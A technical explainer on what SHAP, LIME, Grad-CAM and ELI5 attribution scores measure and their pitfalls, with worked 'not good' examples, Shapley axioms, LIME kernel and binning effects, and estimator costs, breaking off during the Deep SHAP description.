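# SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and ELI5: what feature-attribution scores do and do not show

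## What is a feature-attribution score?

A feature-attribution score is a number that expresses how much one input of a machine-learning model influenced the model's output. For example, a bank's model might turn an applicant's income, debts and age into a probability of default. A feature-attribution method takes that model and one of its predictions and returns a score for each of the three inputs. In a text, the scores usually belong to words, while in an image they belong to patches or regions and software shows them as a coloured overlay.

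SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and ELI5 are widely used tools for computing such scores, and all date from 2016 or 2017. LIME, some of SHAP's algorithms and an older technique called permutation importance work on any model. Grad-CAM works only on neural networks of a certain design, and much of ELI5 relies on the internals of particular model types.

### Models as functions and as black boxes

For the purpose of attribution, a trained model is a function *f* that takes a list of features and returns an output. A feature is one input variable, such as an income, a word or a patch of an image. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The output being explained has to be a single number, so for a classifier with many categories, the user picks one category and explains the model's score for it.

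A model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results needs little explanation, because a reader can inspect the weights directly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, calls a simple model its own best explanation. But the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that "even experts struggle to interpret", such as ensembles of many decision trees or neural networks with many layers. People call large models black boxes for two reasons. Nobody can follow a prediction through all the numbers inside such a model, even when every number is available, and a company may let outsiders only submit inputs and see outputs.

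Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish interpretability from explainability in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Interpretability is the extent to which people can directly understand a model's structure and how it reaches a prediction. Explainability covers algorithms that explain a model's predictions, sometimes only by querying the model. Feature attribution belongs under explainability. It is a post hoc explanation, which an analyst computes after training for a model that was not built to provide explanations.

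People want such explanations largely because accuracy figures alone can hide a serious fault. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the category that the model had to predict. The correlation was present in both the training and validation data, so a model could rely on it and still appear highly accurate in testing. A list of scores with the patient ID near the top would expose the problem quickly.

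A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. For example, the word "good" may raise a model's rating of most film reviews, but not of a particular review that contains "not good".

Many attribution methods alter the input, run the model on the altered copy, called a perturbation, and record how much the output changes. The most common alteration is to remove a feature, but most models need a value for every feature. A loan model, for example, cannot run with the income left blank, so the method has to fill in a substitute, such as zero, the average income or incomes drawn from other applicants. The reference input or background data used to represent an absent feature is called the baseline. Covert, Lundberg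 and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they track, and how they summarise the results for each feature.

### What the four names refer to

The four names do not stand for four comparable methods.

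| Name | What it is | What it explains | Which parts work on any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A method, and a library that implements it | One prediction | The whole method |
| SHAP | A definition of a score, a family of estimators, and a library | One prediction; users often average the scores over a dataset | The general estimators only |
| Grad-CAM | A method for networks with convolutional feature maps, with several implementations | One prediction, usually about an image | None |
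| ELI5 | A library that gathers several methods | One prediction or the whole model, depending on the function | LIME and permutation importance only |

A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method needs something from inside the model, such as weights, tree splits or gradients. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is model-agnostic. It feeds altered copies of one input to the model and fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near that input. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted one procedure that could compare very different models and work with classifiers that nobody had invented yet.

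SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is harder to classify because the name covers both a definition and the methods for computing it. The definition rests on the Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's average added contribution over all the orders in which players can join a cooperative game. Computing it exactly usually takes too much computation, so Lundberg and Lee described several approximations. Two of them, Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP, treat the model as a black box. Others are faster because they use the structure of one type of model. SHAP's current *API Reference* likewise lists Kernel and Partition explainers for the output of any function, and others for tree ensembles, linear models, additive models and deep networks. It also includes a wrapper around LIME, so a person who "used SHAP" may have run any of a dozen algorithms.

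Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) needs access to a network's feature maps and gradients. Feature maps are grids of numbers in a convolutional layer that record where in the image certain visual patterns occur. The gradient is the rate at which the score for a class changes as those numbers change. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied the method to convolutional networks that classify images, write captions and answer questions about pictures, without changing or retraining any of them. It cannot be used on a decision tree, which has no feature maps, or on a model behind a query-only interface, which does not provide gradients.

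ELI5 takes its name from the phrase "explain like I'm five". According to ELI5's *Overview*, the library displays the weights of linear models, the feature importances of tree ensembles and Grad-CAM overlays for image classifiers, among other things. It uses code written for each of these model types. For all other models, ELI5's *Inspecting Black-Box Estimators* describes two methods. LIME explains single predictions, while permutation importance assesses the model as a whole by shuffling one feature's values across a dataset and measuring how much worse the model then performs.

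Even a method that works on any model makes assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, concludes that no attribution method is free of them. Each method requires a choice of baseline, a way of generating perturbations, or a rule for dividing credit among features, and software usually makes that choice by default. A very small model can show how much the scores depend on it.

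### How much did each word contribute to "not good"?

Suppose that a sentiment model reads a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means that the text is favourable. It gives these outputs:

- "not good": 0.2
- "good" alone: 0.9
- "not" alone: 0.3
- no words at all: 0.5

The prediction to explain is 0.2. The natural baseline is the empty text, for which the output is 0.5, so the two words together changed the output by −0.3. How much of that change should be attributed to each word?

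An obvious approach is to remove one word at a time from the full text. Without "not" the output would be 0.9, so "not" contributes 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Without "good" it would be 0.3, so "good" contributes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. An equally obvious approach is to start from the empty text and add one word at a time. Then "not" contributes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and "good" contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4.

| Procedure | Score for "not" | Score for "good" | Sum |
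|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one word from "not good" | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Add one word to the empty text | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The two procedures assign opposite signs to the word "good". According to one, the word made the text look slightly worse, and according to the other, much better. Neither pair of scores adds up to the −0.3 to be explained. Both pairs therefore lack completeness, the property that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline average (here 0.5, the output for the empty text). Completeness is also called local accuracy or efficiency.

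The trouble arises because the two words interact. If each word had a fixed effect, −0.2 for "not" and +0.4 for "good", the model would return 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 for the full text. It returns 0.2. The missing −0.5 is an interaction, an effect that arises only when both words are present. Adding each word separately to the empty text leaves the interaction out. Removing each word separately from the full text includes the whole interaction in both words' scores, and so counts it twice. Covert and colleagues make the same criticism of both procedures in general terms, saying that each relies on a single comparison per feature and neglects complex interactions.

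The advantage of these procedures is that they require little computation. They use only the starting input and one altered input for each feature. Testing every combination of present and absent words would take four inputs for a text of two words, but more than a million for a text of twenty.

The four outputs fully describe how this model treats these two words, present or absent, but they do not determine how to divide the −0.5 between them. Better data would not change this, because the division depends on a choice of rule. SHAP averages each word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added, while LIME fits a weighted linear approximation to the outputs.

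The baseline affects the scores as much as the rule does. If we compare "not good" with "good" instead of with the empty text, the change to explain is −0.7, and all of it is attributed to "not", the only word that differs. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example, in which a model multiplies two numbers and two baselines produce different scores for the same prediction. Both sets of scores are correct because each describes a different comparison.

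### What people take a score to mean

When an analyst has chosen a rule and a baseline and reports that a feature has a high score, readers tend to take the score to show what the model used, what would change the output, or what causes the outcome in the world. These three things can differ even in simple cases.

A model might return 0.95 for a review that contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, and 0.5 for a review that contains neither. If a review contains both words, deleting either one leaves the output at 0.95 because the other is still there. Anyone who judges whether the model uses a word by deleting only that word will conclude that neither word matters, even though the model uses both.

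The size of a score is also a poor guide to how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a SHAP score equals the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose a model of house prices adds 2,000 dollars for every square metre, and the average area in the dataset is 100 square metres. A flat of 130 square metres then gets a score of 60,000 dollars for its area, but one more square metre would raise its predicted price by only 2,000 dollars. Sarpong and Commey found published applied work that misreads a feature's score as the change in the prediction from one more unit of that feature. They also found claims in such work that a high-scoring feature matters more for the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports either claim without strong further assumptions.

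It is also harder to draw conclusions about the underlying phenomenon from a score because, as Vidal and Ferry point out, several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. A score describes one of those models, and the same feature might score near zero in another that is just as accurate.

A SHAP score can accurately describe how a model uses a feature without showing how that feature affects the outcome in the world. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, gives a simulated example. They trained a model to predict which customers would renew a software subscription. The SHAP scores correctly showed that the model predicted a higher chance of renewal for customers who had reported more bugs. But the researchers had written the simulation so that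 reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. Customers who need the product report more bugs and also renew more often. Persuading customers to file more reports would therefore raise the predicted renewal rate without changing actual renewals.

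## How does LIME explain one prediction?

LIME runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that a simple formula may imitate a complex model well enough close to a single input, even if no simple formula can imitate it everywhere.

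### The algorithm

LIME first describes the input as a list of ones and zeros, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. In a text, each entry stands for a word, with 1 for present and 0 for removed. In an image, each entry stands for a superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels, and 0 means LIME has greyed the patch out. The model may work with something much harder to read, such as long lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words. For an input *x*, the list *x′* is all ones because nothing has been removed yet.

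LIME then creates perturbations. It picks at random how many ones to keep and which ones, turns each resulting list *z′* back into a real text or image *z*, and records the model's output *f(z)*. A copy that has lost one word resembles the original more than a copy that has lost ten, so LIME gives each copy a weight according to its distance *D* from the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This function, the proximity kernel, gives the unaltered input (distance 0) a weight of 1. The weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.

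The surrogate *g* adds up one weight for every word or patch that is present. LIME chooses those weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss L sums the squared gaps between the model's output and the surrogate's, weighting each by the copy's closeness to the original input, so an error on a close copy adds more to L than an equal error on a distant one. In its general form, LIME selects the surrogate *g* that minimises L + Ω(g), where Ω penalises complicated surrogates. For text and images, Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* features and infinite otherwise, which limits the length of the explanation.

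Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. They then refit the selected features' weights by least squares, without the penalty. In 2016, a laptop took under 3 seconds to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about 10 minutes, nearly all of it spent running the network.

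The published library differs from this procedure. According to LIME's documentation, the final fit is by default a ridge regression, which shrinks all weights slightly. The library uses Lasso to select features only if the user requests it. Otherwise, it adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and keeps the features with the largest weights if the user wants more.

### "Not good" under different kernels

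The sentiment model from the previous section returns 0.2 for "not good", 0.9 for "good", 0.3 for "not" and 0.5 for the empty text. A two-word text has only four possible copies, so LIME needs no random sampling. The surrogate has three numbers to fit: a constant, a weight for "not" and a weight for "good".

Suppose the kernel gives weight 1 to the full text, 0.5 to each single word and 0.1 to the empty text. The best fit then has an intercept of 0.83 and coefficients of −0.6 for "not" and 0 for "good". If all four copies count equally, the intercept is 0.625 and the coefficients are −0.45 for "not" and 0.15 for "good". The model, the text and the outputs are the same in both cases, so changing the kernel is enough to move "good" from irrelevant to favourable.

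The exponential formula can also make the score for "good" negative. The table uses Euclidean distance, so D² is the number of missing words.

| Weights for both words, one word, no words | Score for "not" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.02, 0.0003 (kernel width 0.5) | −0.69 | −0.09 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0.37, 0.14 (kernel width 1) | −0.57 | +0.03 |
| 1, 1, 1 (very large kernel width) | −0.45 | +0.15 |

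As the kernel narrows, the scores approach −0.7 and −0.1, the values obtained earlier by removing one word at a time from the full text. With a wide kernel, the scores also reflect the effect of "good" when "not" is absent. Neither choice is a mistake, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which neighbourhood they describe. LIME also does not guarantee completeness. The scores in the last row add up to the −0.3 to be explained, but this happens only with two features, and the scores in the second row add up to −0.6. Kernel SHAP, covered in the next section, uses the same kind of regression but chooses the weights so that the scores are Shapley values.

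### What a weighted sum cannot express

The surrogate cannot match all four outputs with any kernel, because a weighted sum cannot represent the interaction between the two words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is sharply non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user.

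The library returns such a measure, R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is useful, but a high value means only that the surrogate fits well in the neighbourhood the kernel defines, and a narrower neighbourhood is usually easier to fit. In the example, the weighted R² is 0.90 for the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and 0.78 for equal weights. The surrogate with the higher R² gives "good" a score of zero, although adding "good" to an empty text raises the output by 0.4.

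The choice of interpretable representation also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is spread over the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label, though LIME would still return a score for every patch.

### Columns of numbers

The version of LIME for tabular data, such as loan applications, requires a training dataset. The library's tutorial on nbviewer explains that LIME uses this dataset to compute the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of each numerical column and the frequency of each category.

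*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what the default code does with these statistics. The code cuts each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles. For every perturbed copy, it picks a random bin in each column and draws a number from within that bin. The entry in *z′* is 1 if the number falls in the same bin as the applicant's own value and 0 otherwise. A score therefore belongs to a range, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000", not to the exact income. Because the code draws each column separately, it ignores correlations and can produce applicants who could not exist.

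The tabular version is also less local than its name suggests. The perturbed copies come from the whole range of the data, and their distance from the input depends only on the number of columns in which they fall into a different bin. An income just across a bin boundary counts as no closer than the highest income in the dataset. With the default kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, Garreau and von Luxburg's kernel formula gives a weight of about 0.4 even to a copy that differs from the applicant in every column. The library has an option to centre the sampling on the input, but it is off by default.

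All applicants whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. Two almost identical applicants on either side of a bin boundary may get very different explanations.

### Choosing which explanations to read

One explanation shows little about the model as a whole, and reading thousands would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small set of predictions whose explanations together cover the important features.

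The procedure explains every prediction in a dataset and puts the absolute scores in a table, with one row per prediction and one column per feature. Each feature's global importance is the square root of the sum of its column, so a word that matters in many documents ranks above a word that matters in one. The coverage of a set of predictions is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, so a second explanation that uses the same words does not increase coverage.

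Finding the set with the highest coverage is computationally hard, so the procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the prediction that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number the user is willing to read. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a prediction adds less when more are already in the set. This property guarantees that the procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues did not work out a version for images, since a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

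### What the original tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME identifies the features a model uses by applying it to models for which they already knew the answer. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted both to at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered on average more than 90% of those words for both types of model on both datasets. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

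This is good evidence that the method works on simple models under favourable conditions. The researchers drew 15,000 perturbed copies per explanation, three times the library's current default for tabular data, and tuned the settings by cross-validation. Recall also measures only whether a word made the list, not whether its weight had the right sign or size.

In another test, they labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and tested whether a simulated user, reading only the explanation, could tell which predictions would change without those features. LIME beat the three alternatives for all four kinds of model on both datasets. They also built pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on validation data but by at least 5 points on test data. The test gap arose because some forests relied more on artificial features that were useless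 outside the training and validation data. Simulated users picked the better forest most reliably when they used LIME with submodular pick, especially when they saw only a few explanations.

The best-known finding is about a classifier trained on messages from 20 newsgroups, a collection of online discussions often used to test text classifiers. The classifier separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and was right on 94% of messages outside its training set. For one prediction, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

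The researchers checked the suspicion on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects. The original classifier was right on only 57.3% of them. A version trained without many of the suspect words reached 69.0%, although it had scored lower than the original on the newsgroup messages, at 88.6%. This test on new data confirmed the fault the scores had suggested. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran experiments with people, including one using photographs of huskies and wolves that a later section describes.

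### Sampling noise, kernel width and cancelled scores

LIME draws its perturbed copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on the same input and counted how often each feature ranked among the top features. For one newsgroup message about encryption, the same relevant words, such as "crypto", appeared every time. For another message, and for several inputs in artificial data, the selection varied or consisted of uninformative words. A model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, gave consistent lists over 50 runs. How much the explanations vary therefore depends on the model and input, and one run does not show how much they vary.

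The researchers also found an error in their tests on artificial data that repetition would not fix. The data had eight features and six regions, with three features deciding the label in each region. In some regions, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions and missed those that mattered within the region. When the researchers reduced the spread of the sampling by a factor of ten for one such input, the local features appeared in the explanation. Some of the original mismatch may be due to the random forest being explained, which may not have learned the rule that generated the data.

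The choice of kernel width can make LIME miss a feature, even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, applied a slightly simplified tabular LIME to a model with ten inputs that computes 10 times the first minus 10 times the second. With a kernel width of 1, LIME correctly gave weight to those two features and almost none to the other eight. But it scored the two at about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model uses both equally strongly. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg also showed mathematically that the surrogate's prediction for the input is generally wrong, however many copies LIME draws. They advise against reading much into the size of the scores.

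The default code behaves better when the model is linear. An analysis of the code shows that kernel width then has no effect on the scores. The width still matters for other models. In a test on wine data, changing it reversed the sign of a score, as it does for "good" in the table above.

The bins can cancel a score in the default code too. For a linear model, a feature's score tends towards

score = weight in the model × (mean of the input's own bin − average of the means of the other bins)

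LIME's score for a feature can depend on how many bins the feature's values are divided into. For example, a model multiplies a feature by 10, the data are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input value is 1. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input is in the third bin and the other three means average −0.83, so the score is 10 × (2.5 + 0.83) ≈ 33. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input is in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the score is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment with ten features at once, where going from four bins to five brought every score close to zero, whatever the model's weights.

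The same theory also shows that, with enough perturbed copies, the scores settle on fixed values, features that the model ignores get a score of zero, and scores for linear models are proportional to the model's weights, apart from the cancellation just described. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) extends the theory to text and finds the explanations meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about images for linear models and simple shape detectors. It also shows that for smooth models a patch's score resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, a measure that accumulates the model's gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one. These guarantees cover models much simpler than the ones people usually want explained.

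### Remedies and the state of the library

The most direct remedy for noise is to draw more copies, but the number needed may be large. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable variant of LIME, includes a theorem giving a number of copies that is sufficient for standard LIME. That number grows by a factor of more than 16 with each additional feature, and grows further as the kernel narrows. It is an upper limit, so fewer copies may be enough in practice, but an image with a hundred patches is a harder case than a table with five columns. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but not more accurate. Repeating the run with different seeds and reporting the spread, as Zhang and colleagues did, at least shows which features consistently appear on the list.

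For the other problems, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a large kernel width, which avoids the range where scores vanish or change sign, and, if exact values matter, thinner bins or none. But a large kernel width conflicts with the aim of describing the model close to one input. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) found similar trade-offs among the many proposed variants of LIME in *Which LIME should I trust?*. For example, a variant that describes the neighbourhood more accurately may need more computation, and one that saves computation may be less stable. No setting is best for every purpose, so Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the neighbourhood they used along with the scores.

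The original LIME library is unlikely to adopt these improvements. The latest release on PyPI, the index from which most people install Python software, is version 0.2.0.1 from June 2020, so a standard install still provides code from that year. The code repository is still open, but ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, recorded the last change in July 2024, 124 unresolved issues, and no activity in the 90 days before August 2025.

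## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its features?

SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as their joint winnings. A feature's score is its Shapley value, a share that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953. This share is the feature's average effect on the prediction over every order in which the features could be added, so it falls between the scores from the two one-word-at-a-time procedures that disagreed about "not good".

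### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function *v*, where *v(S)* is the amount that a subset *S* of the players can earn. In feature attribution, *v(S)* is the model's output when the features in *S* are present and the baseline replaces the rest. The sentiment model's four outputs form a complete value function for two players: 0.5 for no words, 0.3 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.2 for both.

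Suppose the players arrive one at a time and each receives the change in the total that their arrival causes. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all orders of arrival. Two words have only two orders:

| Order | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" arrives first | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.3 |
| "good" arrives first | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | −0.3 |
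| Average | −0.45 | +0.15 | −0.3 |

In each row the amounts add up to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, because each step starts from the output where the previous step ended. The averages therefore also add up to −0.3, so the scores satisfy completeness.

With more features, many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them. For *M* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

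where the sum runs over all subsets *S* that do not contain *i*, and |S| is the number of features in *S*. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* joins *S*. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three features, for example, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, each of the two single features 1/6, and the pair 1/3. Every subset size has the same total weight.

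### What makes the rule unique

Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary compromise. The argument for it is Shapley's proof that no other rule meets four requirements:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together, beyond what the empty set earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset receive the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the total receives nothing.
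- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Sarpong and Commey give the idea of the proof, which the "not good" example illustrates. The value function is the sum of three simple games. The first has value −0.2 whenever "not" is present, the second has value +0.4 whenever "good" is present, and the third has value −0.5 only when both are. The dummy and efficiency requirements give "not" all of the −0.2 and "good" all of the +0.4, and symmetry splits the −0.5 evenly between them. Additivity then gives −0.2 − 0.25 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for "good". Any value function breaks up into games of this kind in exactly one way, so the four requirements allow only one set of scores.

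Shapley values had reached machine learning before SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used them to explain single predictions in 2010, estimating them by sampling. Lundberg and Lee contributed a common framework. They defined an additive explanation as a surrogate of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where *z′* is the same kind of list of ones and zeros that LIME uses, φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, and the other φs are the scores. Six existing methods, LIME among them, produce explanations of this form. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy, their name for completeness, requires the surrogate to return the model's exact output for the input being explained. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is absent from that input. Consistency concerns a change to the model: if adding a feature now raises the output by at least as much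 as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

According to their theorem, only the Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME, as the previous section showed, does not guarantee local accuracy.

The theorem also needs symmetry. Lundberg and Lee (2016) listed it as an assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but their 2017 paper treats it as redundant. The rule that always adds "not" before "good" is a counterexample. It gives −0.2 and −0.1, the first row of the table above, and it satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency as the 2017 paper defines them, so only symmetry excludes it. Adding symmetry as an axiom is easy and few people would object, but the even split of the −0.5 then comes from an assumption about fairness between features, not from accuracy.

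The theorem also guarantees a unique division only once somebody has fixed the value of every subset, a limit that users often overlook. It doesn't specify how to fix those values. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the features in the subset, which the next section compares with the alternatives. Each choice has its own unique Shapley values. For instance, if a different way of blanking out the text raised the output for no words from 0.5 to 0.6 and left the other three outputs unchanged, the scores would be −0.5 and +0.1.

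### The same scores from a regression

Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values from LIME's kind of regression by changing the weight of each altered copy:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula divides by zero when no features or all features are present. These two copies have infinite weight, so in practice the surrogate has to match the model's output on them exactly.

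For "not good", the exact matches require φ₀ = 0.5 and φ_not + φ_good = −0.3. The two single-word copies each have weight 1/(2 · 1 · 1) = 0.5, so the regression minimises

0.5 · (0.3 − 0.5 − φ_not)² + 0.5 · (0.9 − 0.5 − φ_good)²

Substituting φ_good = −0.3 − φ_not turns this into 0.5 · (φ_not + 0.2)² + 0.5 · (φ_not + 0.7)². The minimum is halfway between −0.2 and −0.7, at φ_not = −0.45, which makes φ_good +0.15. These values equal the averages over the two orders.

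In the previous section, LIME gave the same two scores as SHAP when all four copies counted equally, but its intercept was 0.625, so its surrogate did not match the model's output. The scores agree only because there are two features, and with three or more, equal weights generally give scores that differ from SHAP's.

The Shapley kernel gives the most weight to copies that keep very few or nearly all of the input's features. With ten features, a copy that keeps one gets the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and about 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME's kernel instead weights copies by their closeness to the input, so the weight only falls as features are removed. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained a decision tree that used ten features and found that LIME's exponential kernel reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

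### Where the interaction goes

The word "good" alone raises the output by 0.4, and SHAP adds half of the −0.5 interaction with "not" to give it a score of +0.15. Nobody can recover these two effects from the scores, because a model in which the words do not interact can produce the same scores. For example, a second model could return 0.5 for no words, 0.05 for "not", 0.65 for "good" and 0.2 for both. Its scores for "not good" are also −0.45 and +0.15, yet adding "good" to "not" raises its output by 0.15 and lowers the first model's by 0.1.

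SHAP interaction values keep some of the lost information. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, proposed them as a table with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal holds what they call main effects. Each other cell holds half of the interaction between two features, so that each row adds up to the feature's ordinary SHAP score:

| | "not" | "good" | Row total |
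|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| "good" | −0.25 | +0.40 | +0.15 |

For the second model, the off-diagonal cells would be zero, which separates the two cases.

In a model of mortality trained on a US health survey, the interaction between age and sex showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at about age 60. Ordinary scores did not show this clearly, because being male raised the predicted risk at every age. In a model of kidney disease, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high.

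The table is complete for two features, but with more features it has no cell for effects that need three at once, so it spreads them over the existing cells. Suppose a model returns 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature's score is 1/3, each off-diagonal cell is 1/4, and each diagonal cell is −1/6, although no feature has any effect on its own. A diagonal cell is what remains of a feature's score after subtracting the off-diagonal cells in its row. It equals the effect of the feature alone only if no interaction involves more than two features.

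### Why exact scores are expensive

The formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. If the baseline is 100 rows of background data, each output is an average over 100 runs of the model, so evaluating 2,000 subsets takes 200,000 runs.

There is probably no fast way to compute exact Shapley values for every model. Lundberg and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows one. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, add that the problem stays NP-hard even if each score only has to be within a fixed percentage of its true value. Practical methods either use the structure of one type of model or accept an error measured against the scores as a whole, which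 can be large relative to a small score.

| Estimator | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Inputs and outputs | An estimate that varies with the random draw |
| Kernel SHAP | Inputs and outputs | The same, unless it evaluates every subset |
| Linear SHAP | The weights of a linear model | Exact scores if the features are independent |
| Deep SHAP | The layers of a neural network | An approximation, however long it runs |
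| Tree SHAP | The splits of a tree ensemble | Exact scores for its own way of leaving features out |

Permutation sampling applies the definition directly by drawing random orders, adding the features one by one in each, and averaging the changes in the prediction. One order of *M* features takes *M* + 1 evaluations and gives one contribution for every feature. The estimate is correct on average, but its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

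Kernel SHAP samples subsets of features and solves the regression on that sample. Each model run helps to estimate all the scores at once. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee got more accurate estimates with fewer model runs this way than by sampling the Shapley formula directly.

### Linear models and neural networks

For a linear model with weights *w*, Linear SHAP needs no sampling:

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

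Lundberg and Lee give the model's constant *b* as the starting value φ₀, but the scores add up to the prediction only if φ₀ is the average prediction. Suppose the earlier house-price model, which adds 2,000 dollars per square metre, also has a constant of 50,000 dollars. If the average area is 100 square metres, the average prediction is 250,000 dollars. Adding the 130-square-metre flat's score of 60,000 gives 310,000, which is the model's prediction for that flat. Starting from the constant instead would give 110,000.

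Deep SHAP extends this to neural networks by working backwards through the layers. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each neuron's value for the input with its value for a reference input. For each component of the network, Deep SHAP computes that component's SHAP scores and divides each score by the difference between the corresponding input and its reference value. It then multiplies these ratios along the connections, as one multiplies derivatives in the chain rule.

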